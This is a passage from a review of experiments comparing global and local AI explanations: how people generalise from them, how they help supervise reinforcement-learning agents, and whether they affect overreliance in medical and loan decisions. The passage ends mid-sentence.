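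A one-sentence rule would describe this model completely, but a global list of feature importance would not show that type of work and location raise the risk only in combination. It would list each with the same average size of effect, five points. Whether a global explanation corrects a false generalisation therefore depends on its form.

People generalise from local explanations because they usually want to know about more than one case. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of text. After seeing that some strongly positive or negative words contribute heavily to its output, people conclude that all such words do. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) suggests that such mistakes arise when an explanation shows which inputs mattered but not how the system interpreted them, so people assume it interpreted them as they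 would have.

People also misread global explanations. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people explanations of simple models and asked them to judge statements, some of which followed from the explanation and some of which it gave no information about. Participants drew conclusions about individual cases from global explanations, as well as general conclusions from local ones. They most often read too much into the formats they understood best, which were feature importance and a picture of the model's decision regions. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised that it left the question open.

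One remedy might be to show two explanations together, so that each corrects misreadings the other invites. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes this. For example, readers may assume that a counterfactual ranks the features by importance, which it does not. An importance list next to it would supply the ranking.

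People sometimes generalise very well without any explanation. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met three conditions: the idea behind it came readily to mind, that idea formed a single concept, and people applied the concept much as the algorithm did. When any condition failed, accuracy averaged 54%, barely better than guessing.

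Technical complexity made little difference to whether people could predict a ranking. They could predict one based on toxicity, which used deep learning, but not one based on a simple count of first-person pronouns, because hardly anyone thought of pronouns. These results suggest that a global explanation might help most when a rule is simple but unexpected. One sentence would probably reveal the pronoun rule, but it would help less with a ranking that combined several unrelated conditions or contained random noise. Popowski and colleagues did not test this, since they gave participants no explanations.

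Many of the participants who saw a feed ranked by likes thought that retweets, replies or views counted too, but still predicted well because these numbers tend to rise together. Across the experiment, 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a mental model that had little or nothing in common with the algorithm. Such a person would misjudge a post with many replies and few likes, so a prediction test should include cases where the usual correlations don't hold.

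### Direct comparisons

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared global and local explanations using decision trees that predicted coronary heart disease. The study analysed answers from 49 people recruited online, about four fifths of them aged 18 to 30. Each person read five explanations, all for patients at high risk. One listed features with positive Shapley values. Two were local rules, which gave the branch of the tree that applied to the patient. The other two were global and listed every rule in the tree that led to a high-risk prediction. They also included a local explanation, because they stated which rule applied to the patient.

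After each explanation, participants picked the features they thought mattered to the prediction. They also rated, among other things, whether they now understood how the model would behave for another patient. The table gives this rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Final branches in the tree | Features misjudged | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 6 | 12% | 0.66 |
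| Local rule, smaller tree | 6 | 7% | 0.71 |
| Local rule, larger tree | 9 | 13% | 0.67 |
| Global rules, smaller tree | 6 | 19% | 0.72 |
| Global rules, larger tree | 10 | 30% | 0.74 |

People made significantly more errors with global explanations than with local rules, and more with larger trees than with smaller ones. Their ratings did not differ significantly in either comparison. The explanation that produced the most errors also had the highest average rating for felt understanding.

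The test was harder for readers of the global explanations, so their lower scores are not clear evidence that local explanations work better. The researchers marked each answer against the explanation the reader had been given. Readers of a local rule had to identify the features on one branch, whereas readers of the global rules had to identify every feature in the tree. The scores therefore measure how well people absorbed a text, and the global texts were longer.

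This scoring can miss gaps in a reader's understanding of the system, as the paper's example patient, Mr Bender, shows. His local explanation gives his unhealthy weight and heavy drinking as the reasons for his high risk, and adds that the prediction holds even though he is not a heavy smoker and does not have high cholesterol. A reader could identify all four features and get a perfect score without learning that the same tree also predicts high risk for some patients of healthy weight because of their level of HDL cholesterol, a separate measurement that Mr Bender's explanation does not mention. The study did not include a forward prediction test with such a patient, which could have favoured the global explanation.

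The effect of tree size is also uncertain. The explanations of the larger trees used "even if" to introduce features that pointed against the prediction, and about half or more of the participants left those features out. Most of the errors came from confusion between the cholesterol measurements, so clearer wording might have reduced the errors without making the trees smaller. The trees also came from different groups of patients, so they differed in more than size.

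Asking people which kind of explanation they prefer does not reveal which kind they understand better. Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped participants by their ratings and scores. Eleven strongly preferred local explanations, and 16 strongly preferred global ones but criticised the wording. The other 22 had weaker preferences but rated global explanations highest. All three groups made more errors with the global explanations.

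Recommender systems are a harder case because users decide for themselves what counts as a good recommendation. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues ran two studies of a system that recommends research papers, each with 30 computer science researchers. The system gives every term a weight and recommends papers whose terms score highly. The global explanation listed the 80 terms with the most weight and let users search the others. The local explanation listed two to four terms that had contributed strongly to one recommendation, chosen partly at random for variety.

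In the first study, participants spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their choice. Fifteen used the global and local explanations in turn, and the other 15 had both together. People with both agreed more strongly that they could explain how they wanted the system to change (p = 0.015 compared with global alone, and p = 0.030 compared with local alone). Participants rated their own ability, and the researchers did not check it. None of the study's results stayed significant after correction for the number of tests, which guards against chance findings.

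The second study added tests of understanding on two ready-made feeds. Participants judged six recommendations, half of them irrelevant, to test whether they could spot false positives (irrelevant papers the system had recommended). They also put three papers in the order the system would, a small forward prediction test of whether they could spot false negatives (relevant papers the system would rank too low). Neither test showed a significant difference between global, local and combined explanations, and the self-rated advantage of having both did not appear again.

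The evidence that global explanations are more efficient comes from how long people took on one of the feeds, about misinformation on social media. People given only the global explanation finished the false-negative task faster than those given both kinds (p = 0.018), but not significantly faster than those given only local ones (p = 0.135). In the false-positive task, people given either kind alone were faster than those given both. These differences may only mean that one explanation takes less time to read than two. Radensky and colleagues had not planned the comparisons in advance and did not correct them for multiple testing. In a later study with time limits, no kind of explanation made people noticeably better at finding either type of error.

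The two feeds still suggest that people can easily spot an unwanted term on a global list, but have to know what they are looking for to notice a missing one. The misinformation feed had drifted towards papers about the coronavirus, and someone who saw "covid" among the top terms could guess that it would miss other kinds of misinformation. The other feed, on educational technology for diverse users, neglected papers on gender. Its top terms referred to ethnic diversity, which did belong to the topic, so a reader had to notice that terms about gender were missing. The speed differences did not appear for this feed.

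### Recent prediction tests

A search of recent preprints found no forward prediction experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares global with local explanations of a classifier or recommender. Two experiments from 2026 each tested only one kind of explanation.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested local explanations by showing 200 people graphs of values changing over time. On each graph, they highlighted the stretch that had supposedly decided the AI's answer. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the answer for 20 more, with highlights but no feedback. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew which stretch mattered and could make 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighting correct.

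People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With less correct highlighting, fewer people worked out the pattern, rather than everyone scoring slightly lower. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance, so high fidelity is not enough for people to find the general rule behind a series of local explanations. Some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Self-ratings matched accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and operators usually can't tell whether they are.

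*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two global explanations of a neural network: a set of weights and a small decision tree. One group of participants saw weights, another saw trees, and a third saw a mixture of the two. In 40 trials with feedback, 340 people predicted how the network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. Both kinds of explanation matched the network on 90% of cases, and participants who guessed would have predicted its classification correctly 50% of the time.

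For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of classifications correctly, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. For wines, people working from memory did better if they had learned the weights (72.3%) rather than the tree (63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees suited the mushroom data because its features had less linear effects and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. People's accuracy can differ by 13 percentage points between two global explanations of the same system, so a comparison of global with local explanations could easily depend on which global format the researchers chose. The results come only from people who could read the explanations, as another 300 failed a comprehension check and did not take part.

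The tree was hard to remember. When it disappeared from the screen, accuracy fell to 63.9% for both wines and mushrooms, while people who had learned the weights did about as well without them on screen. Operators who study a system's rules during training may therefore still need to see those rules when they make decisions.

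## Which kind helps people understand agents that act over many steps?

The classifiers and recommenders in these comparisons handle each case separately, but an agent makes a long series of linked decisions, often choosing an action for its later effects. The main experiments use reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. These agents play simple games or drive simulated cars, and none is a language-model agent.

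Many such agents choose by comparing Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual. Distant rewards typically count for less. A Pacman agent may turn away from a row of food because the other corridor leads to a more valuable pill ten moves later. An explanation that highlights part of the screen may show where the pill is, but the viewer still has to work out the plan. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that a decision may depend as much on what the agent expects to happen as on what it currently observes.

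A global explanation of an agent describes its policy, its way of choosing an action in any situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and adds a category between global and local for explanations of one sequence of actions. Researchers have not agreed on a standard classification.

### How HIGHLIGHTS selects scenes

Nobody can watch an agent in every situation, and most of what it does is uneventful. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, builds a strategy summary from the moments when the choice of action matters most. It scores each situation, or state, by the gap between the best and worst actions available:

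importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

Suppose a self-driving car has three possible actions, with these Q-values:

| Situation | Keep speed | Brake | Change lane | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 40 | 37 | 39 | 3 | 1 |
| Car ahead brakes, next lane free | −20 | 30 | 26 | 50 | 4 |
| Car ahead brakes, next lane full | −20 | 30 | −15 | 50 | 45 |

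HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the empty road and show the other two. It runs the agent through many simulations, keeps the few highest-scoring states and cuts a short clip around each, so viewers see what happened before and after the decision. The most important states may all look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids scenes that closely resemble those already in the summary.

The last column shows an alternative score that some of the later Pacman studies use. The Atari version of Pacman has nine actions, several of which do the same thing, and agents ignore some completely. The Q-values of ignored actions can be arbitrarily low, which makes the gap to the worst action meaningless. But the alternative has a drawback too, because it would rank the second situation almost as low as the empty road, since the car has two good ways out.

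### Strategy summaries and saliency maps in Pacman

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested video summaries of three Pacman agents. One agent had learned from the normal game score, one received reward only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 online participants watched a five-clip video of each agent. Two of the four groups saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other two saw clips sampled at random. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map, a green overlay marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's move.

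No group received only local explanations, because the researchers reasoned that a local explanation always concerns some state, and that choosing which states to explain is already a global decision. All four groups therefore watched the agent behave, and the researchers tested global information by comparing well-chosen scenes with random ones. The random clips with saliency maps came closest to a purely local explanation.

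To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants to pick up to three objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Participants gained points for correct choices and lost points for wrong ones. To measure trust, the researchers asked participants which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf, and paid a bonus for choosing the one with the higher game score.

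| What participants saw | Object score, all three agents | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips and saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips and saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

HIGHLIGHTS clips significantly improved the object score, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). They also helped people choose the better agent, but this improvement was significant only without saliency maps (p = 0.014). People who watched random clips did little better than chance at choosing the better agent.

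Saliency maps made no significant difference to either measure, though two results suggest they may have some value. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062). Among those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, people with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents relied on the area immediately around Pacman. The summaries were more useful for identifying what each agent was trying to achieve.

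Participants rarely used the maps. When those who had them explained their answers about strategy, fewer than one in three explanations mentioned the green highlighting. Some people in pilot studies thought widely scattered highlights meant that an agent was good because it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. The maps also changed little from one action to another, so they could not have shown clearly why an agent went left instead of right.

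### Splitting up the expected reward

Reward decomposition is a local method that addresses this last problem. The designer divides the reward into meaningful types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type. It then adds them up to choose an action:

Q(action) = Q₁(action) + Q₂(action) + …

In the second situation in the driving example, with the next lane free, the car might have these estimates:

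| Action | Reward from speed | Expected loss from crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 31 | −1 | 30 |
| Change lane | 36 | −10 | 26 |
| Keep speed | 15 | −35 | −20 |

The operator sees the parts as coloured bars. Here they show that the car brakes instead of changing lane because the lower crash risk outweighs the lost speed. The bars have high fidelity because they show the same numbers the agent uses to choose. A saliency map, by contrast, comes from an analysis after training and may not match the agent's reasoning.

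*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with the same four-way design, but with reward bars instead of saliency maps. One had 127 participants and four agents driving on a highway, and the other had 159 participants and three Pacman agents. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent.

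Reward bars improved accuracy in both experiments. People who saw bars on randomly chosen scenes did better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars (p = 0.017 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS videos improved accuracy over random videos only in Pacman (p = 0.002). Showing bars on HIGHLIGHTS scenes was not significantly better overall than showing them on random scenes in either experiment.

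The combination looked more useful when an agent's priorities were close. A highway agent named "Fast and Furious" earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows the share of participants who ranked these two priorities correctly, and the results for a Pacman agent that only slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills.

| What participants saw | Fast and Furious | Blue ghost agent |
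|---|---|---|
| Random videos | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

These differences are uncertain. For Fast and Furious, the 95% confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap widely (34–54% and 41–69%). There were three possible answers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. No group did better than that for the blue ghost agent, and with HIGHLIGHTS scenes the bars made practically no difference.

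Participants' impressions again did not match their results. In the highway task, the groups did not differ in confidence or satisfaction. In Pacman, people who saw reward bars understood the agents' priorities better than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but were about as satisfied.

### Why local explanations helped in only one study

The two studies differ in at least three ways, and each could explain why local explanations did so much better in the second. The most obvious difference is the explanation method. A saliency map shows where the relevant information is on the screen, but viewers must infer how it affects a long-term plan. Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain.

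The two studies also used different formats. Huber and colleagues laid their maps over moving video, where viewers found them hard to follow. Septon and colleagues showed the reward bars next to still images, which people could study at their own pace. This makes their result for the combination harder to interpret, because participants who had both kinds of explanation saw the scenes that HIGHLIGHTS selected but not the clips around them. A summary that kept its videos might have added more.

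Finally, the task suited the bars, because participants had to rank the agent's rewards and the bars showed the agent's estimates of those rewards. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left little room for the choice of scenes to help. They also suspect that the highway offered too few distinct kinds of behaviour for a summary to reveal much.

An earlier experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), tested reward bars and saliency maps in the same format, at fixed decision points in a simple strategy game rather than in video. The 124 participants, who had not studied AI, saw one kind, both or neither, and later described how the agent made decisions. Those who saw reward bars described it better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The effect of saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Saliency maps may therefore work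 better in still images than in video, but reward bars seem easier to learn from even when the format is the same.

### Knowing priorities and foreseeing failures

People can know that a car puts speed ahead of lane position without being able to predict where it will crash. Anderson and colleagues also ran a forward prediction test, and its results were much less encouraging than the descriptions. Before each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. Which explanation helped depended on the situation, and no group improved with practice. At three decisions, participants who saw both bars and maps were the least accurate, and those who saw neither were the most accurate. Some of those who saw both tried to account for everything they had seen, when a simple guess about the weakest enemy would have been right.

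Reward bars did expose a flaw in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, even from many actions that attacked enemies. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen reward bars. The flaw did not seem to make the agent attack its allies unnecessarily.

Both methods can miss some failures because they rely on the agent's own Q-values. Suppose the car never learned that motorcycles are dangerous. When a motorcycle brakes ahead, the car rates keeping speed at 40 and braking at 37, just as on an empty road. HIGHLIGHTS gives the scene a low score and leaves it out of the summary. Reward bars would show almost no expected loss from a crash. That could alert an operator who saw the motorcycle, but only if someone had chosen that scene to explain.

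Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) argue in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that if a self-driving car's list of critical situations omits an obvious danger, the operator should be ready to take over in that situation. They tested this idea with 72 people and made-up summaries of an agent playing Pong. People reacted strongly when a scene showed the agent making a wrong move. When a critical scene was missing, they were only slightly more inclined to take over, and the difference was not significant. Almost half of those who had seen the agent act correctly in critical situations still chose to take control in similar ones, a form of underreliance.

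Operators may also need scenes that a fixed summary doesn't include. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) asked 13 graduate students to find what triggered a fault in a simulated car. The car tried to hit other cars once it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen. Five students watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. The other eight used menus to request clips, such as ones where the car started above another car but in a different lane.

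After two example videos of the fault, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS students had the exact trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight others. By the end, only one of the five gave it as their answer, compared with four of the eight. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS students had abandoned the correct trigger for a broader one that was only partly right. They couldn't check cases in which only one of the trigger's two conditions held, and one complained that seeing the same behaviour repeatedly didn't help rule anything out. There were too few students to prove much, but people generally need examples from both sides of an error boundary to locate it.

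### Deciding when to take over

An operator who supervises an agent in real time has to act before a mistake does harm. Without explanations, people tend to wait for visible trouble. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and they usually stepped in when its progress had stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, as judged by the Q-values of a fully trained policy. Operators therefore need to know which action would be better, as well as when to step in.

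Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *Trust me on this*, consider an operator who can take control for a limited time, at a cost. They argue that explaining each state as it occurs and expecting an immediate decision may not be feasible, so the operator should study a summary of the agent's strategy beforehand. They choose the scenes for this summary with what amounts to a forward prediction test, using a simple model in place of a person. They train the model to imitate the agent from a candidate summary alone, then check how well it predicts the agent's actions outside that summary.

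The test car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it either only sped up or only slowed down. Participants watched a five-episode summary that had scored either high or low on the prediction test. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. The 160 participants did better with high-scoring summaries (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the leftmost lane.

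This task is closer to foreseeing failure than ranking an agent's rewards is. But the study compared better summaries with worse ones, and had no group that saw local explanations or no explanations. Participants also knew that they had to intervene in one of the two scenes, whereas a driver must notice the problem in moving traffic and usually shouldn't intervene. Another reason for caution is that, in a pilot study, people who saw a summary containing a collision tended to associate the agent with other collision scenes, regardless of its speed or lane changes.

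Live local explanations can also become outdated, because an agent may change course after giving one. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a teammate that announced its intentions, sometimes aloud, and abandoned some of them partway through. Hearing the announcements damaged people's working bond with the agent, probably because its next action plainly contradicted what they had just heard. An operator who relied on such an announcement could also decide not to intervene because they expected the agent to follow a plan it had already dropped.

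Local explanations may be more useful after a failure, when there is time to study them. Singh and colleagues showed 70 people a simulated robot that failed to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. About half also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated image of what the robot would have needed to see to choose the right action. These images significantly improved people's understanding of why the robot had failed. An operator with that knowledge could put the object back before the next attempt, without retraining the robot. But the researchers had deliberately trained the robot on one fixed layout, so its failures had simpler causes than those of most working robots.

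## Which kind leads people to accept more wrong advice?

Most experiments so far tested what people understood about a system. A smaller number gave people both right and wrong advice and recorded how they responded to each, which tests automation bias more directly. In two of these comparisons, local explanations made people more likely to follow right advice, but none shows that either kind reliably reduces overreliance. Many of the explanations labelled "global" also did not describe how the system decides in general, so the results are weaker evidence about global explanations than they appear to be.

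Other comparisons of global and local explanations did not measure whether people accept wrong advice. Radensky and colleagues note that the comparisons before theirs looked at judgements of fairness or at confidence. A 2025 experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany added explanations to a recruitment dashboard in the form of important features, counterfactuals or a summary of the model's general criteria. It examined how the managers' knowledge of AI affected their opinion and understanding of the explanations, which has little bearing on whether they would accept a bad recommendation.

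### Physicians reading chest X-rays

The most informative comparison took place in 2022, when 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays online with advice from an AI called ChestAId. There were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, and three quarters of the 220 were still in residency training. The researchers told them that the AI performed about as well as experts, but it was simulated, and radiologists had prepared its advice. For each physician, the advice was right on six cases and wrong on two.

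For each case, the physician read a short clinical history and studied the X-ray before seeing the advice. The physician could then accept the advice, edit it, or replace it with a new diagnosis. One group saw local explanations, which were boxes on the X-ray around the areas that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The other group saw "global" explanations, which put a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. For one patient, a 63-year-old man with a cough, the correct advice was pneumonia in the upper part of the right lung. The first group saw a box around the affected area, and the second saw another patient's X-ray with the same kind of pneumonia.

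| | Local (boxes) | "Global" (typical X-ray) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after right advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnoses after wrong advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed significantly more cases correctly with local explanations (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests). Those with local explanations got 7.2% of these cases wrong, compared with 14.7% for those who saw typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, both groups got about three quarters of the cases wrong, and the small difference between them was not significant (p = 0.39).

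These wrong diagnoses measure overreliance imperfectly, because no group worked without the AI and physicians gave no diagnosis before seeing its advice. But the same eight X-rays appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. Across both groups, accuracy was 89% after right advice and 25% after wrong advice, so the advice had a very large effect. The kind of explanation changed accuracy after wrong advice by only 2.5 percentage points.

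The experiment could easily have missed a larger difference. A rough calculation from the counts, which treats every reading as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval from 6 points in favour of the boxes to 11 points in favour of the typical X-rays. The researchers would have needed about 325 readings with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. They had 191 and 238, and they acknowledge that this part of the study may have been too small. The published standard errors for wrong advice are about one point, which fits a sample of all 1,735 readings. With the actual group sizes they would be about three points, so the estimates are less precise than they look. This doesn't affect the significance tests, which come from a separate model.

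Accuracy also depended heavily on the X-ray. After wrong advice, it ranged from 6% for one group on a rib fracture to 58% for one group on a case of pneumonia. Physicians with boxes did better on four of the eight X-rays after wrong advice, and those with typical X-rays did better on the other four. The advantage of boxes after right advice was more consistent, appearing on seven of the eight. It was largest for the rib fracture (64% versus 46%) and a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest (97% versus 80%). Without these two cases, the overall advantage would have been about 4 points instead of 7.5. A box can show a physician where a small fracture is, which a picture of another patient's fracture can't do.

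The result depended on the physicians' expertise and the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, boxes helped physicians who were not radiologists only if the AI's confidence was high (80% or more), and helped radiologists only if it was lower. The researchers suggest that boxes with high confidence especially swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were sceptical of typical X-rays that came with low confidence. But when confidence was high, the boxes also fitted the abnormality more tightly and the comparison images were more typical of the disease, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the stated confidence or the explanations themselves made the difference.

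#### Speed and "simple trust"

The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they called simple trust. They took the percentage by which a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice, or departed from it, and divided it by the number of seconds the physician spent considering the advice. Agreement gives a positive score and disagreement a negative one, and slower decisions of either kind score closer to zero. A physician who fully adopts the advice after 10 seconds would score about twice as high as one who does so after 20.

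Simple trust was higher with boxes than with typical X-rays, both when the advice was right (p < 0.001) and when it was wrong (p = 0.03). The researchers interpret simple trust as reliance without checking, and warn that local explanations, such as the boxes, may increase overreliance.

A less worrying interpretation is that physicians who saw boxes checked the advice just as carefully but finished sooner, because looking at a box takes less time than comparing two whole images. They were not significantly more likely to end up with a wrong diagnosis. The difference in simple trust after wrong advice may therefore come mostly from speed. To distinguish faster checking from less careful checking, researchers would need to observe what physicians looked at before they agreed.

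Physicians rated the AI about equally useful with either kind of explanation and were about equally confident in their diagnoses, so none of these differences showed up in their own ratings.

#### What the result means for oversight

Six of the eight pieces of advice were right, so a physician who accepted everything would have diagnosed 75% of cases correctly. With the same mix of advice, the group averages imply 75.5% accuracy for physicians who saw boxes and 70.5% for those who saw typical X-rays. By the stricter standard of complementarity, physicians who saw boxes added little to the AI, and those who saw typical X-rays did worse than the AI alone. The boxes helped mainly by keeping physicians from rejecting good advice.

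That can still be a reason to choose them. If the measured differences are accurate, typical X-rays would produce more correct diagnoses overall only if the AI was wrong in more than three quarters of cases. Even if typical X-rays improve accuracy after wrong advice by 11 percentage points, the top of the confidence interval, the AI would have to be wrong about 40% of the time for them to produce more correct diagnoses overall. An organisation that employs physicians specifically to catch the AI's mistakes has less reason to be satisfied, since physicians missed about three out of four mistakes with either explanation.

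The result is weak evidence against global explanations in general. The typical X-rays were prototypes, which are only loosely global, and did not show which diseases the AI tends to confuse. Physicians could learn from the explanations that the AI worked by comparing images, but this general fact about the AI would not help them judge a particular diagnosis.

Global explanations also could not have helped physicians foresee errors in this study, because the researchers assigned the wrong advice to cases at random, leaving no pattern of errors for them to discover. Radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand, whereas a real system may highlight the wrong area even when its diagnosis is right. Physicians might then gain less from the boxes.

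### Loan and hiring decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared local explanations with what they call model-centric ones. They combined data from two of their earlier experiments, one about loans and the other about job applications, with a total of 242 people recruited online.

The task was hard in the loan experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025). Most of the 288 participants had little or no experience of approving loans. They practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without it, earning a small bonus for each correct decision. The AI was a real model made of 100 decision trees. Participants saw an accuracy figure of 83%, but the researchers chose the final eight applications so that the AI was right on only five, which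 gave them enough errors to study overreliance.

| AI's recommendation | AI's stated confidence | Share of participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (two applications) | High | 90%, 85% |
| Right (three applications) | Low | 71%, 56%, 44% |
| Wrong (two applications) | High | 85%, 73% |
| Wrong (one application) | Low | 72% |

On average, participants followed the AI on 77% of the applications it got wrong and 69% of those it got right. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, while always following the AI would have given 62.5%. These averages depend heavily on which applications the researchers chose, since there were only eight, but they suggest that participants had little ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The AI's stated confidence influenced participants, but it was unreliable in this experiment because two of the three errors came with high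 confidence.

#### When the AI was right

In the combined analysis of the 1,066 decisions in which the AI was right, local explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46 (p = 0.030), and high AI confidence multiplied them by 2.83 (p < 0.001). Cau and Spano report that local explanations improved accuracy by about 6%. Their regression table implies a slightly larger improvement, from 49% to 59% when the AI's confidence was low and from 73% to 81% when it was high.

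The AI was right in all these cases, so a correct decision meant following it. Local explanations therefore reduced underreliance, as they did for the physicians. This doesn't show that people used the explanations to judge the recommendations, because an explanation that made every recommendation more convincing would have had the same effect.

#### When the AI was wrong and unsure

The AI was wrong with low confidence in only 133 decisions. In those decisions, the effect of local explanations depended on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Participants with a low need for cognition copied the AI's mistakes less often when they saw local explanations, and those with a high need copied them more often. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.041). The reduction in the low-need group was not significant by itself (p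 = 0.10), and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the increase in the high-need group was not either.

The overreliance rates in the paper's text do not match its regression table. For participants with a low need for cognition who saw model-centric explanations, the table gives odds of 4.22 to 1, which is 4.22 / 5.22, or 81%, but the text gives 28%. Local explanations multiply those odds by 0.39, which makes them 1.65 to 1, or 62%. The other two rates can be calculated the same way.

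| Need for cognition | Explanation | Overreliance stated in the text | Overreliance implied by the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

The higher figures are more plausible. In the original loan experiment, 72% of participants followed the AI on the one application where it was wrong and unsure, so a drop to between 11% and 28% would be surprising. Even the implied rates are approximate, because the regression table labels its baseline as the hiring task and so may leave out a term for the difference between the two tasks. Both sets of figures show the same direction for the effects, but they don't support any conclusion beyond that.

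The participant numbers contain a smaller inconsistency. The paper reports 146 people from the loan experiment and 96 from the hiring one, but it has probably swapped the two numbers, which would not change the total. The loan experiment had about 48 people in each of its six groups, so the two groups in the analysis would have about 96. The number of loan decisions also fits 96 people better than 146.

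A more serious limitation is that the analysis reports no comparison for wrong recommendations made with high confidence. In the loan experiment, overreliance on the two applications with such recommendations was 73% and 85%. Confident mistakes are a harder test of whether an explanation helps, because an operator already has some reason to question an AI that reports low confidence.

#### What "model-centric" meant

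Both kinds of explanation in the loan experiment were local. One was a feature attribution, shown as a bar chart. The other was a rule produced by a method called Anchors. The combined analysis treats this rule as model-centric. Each rule lists a few facts about a case, such as a good credit history and a high income, that together almost always determine the AI's answer, whatever the other facts are. The researchers required each rule to predict the AI's answer for at least 95% of the applicants who fit it.

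Such a rule covers more than one applicant, and participants also saw what share of applicants it covered. But the method built each rule to explain one decision, and the next application could come with a different rule. Someone who read eight rules would have seen eight parts of the AI's logic, but the rules might not have covered most applicants or shown how the parts fitted together. The loan results therefore come from comparing two local formats.

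The hiring experiment is harder to classify. The combined analysis describes its second condition as global rules or descriptions of the model's behaviour. However, Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, list these four conditions for the original experiment:

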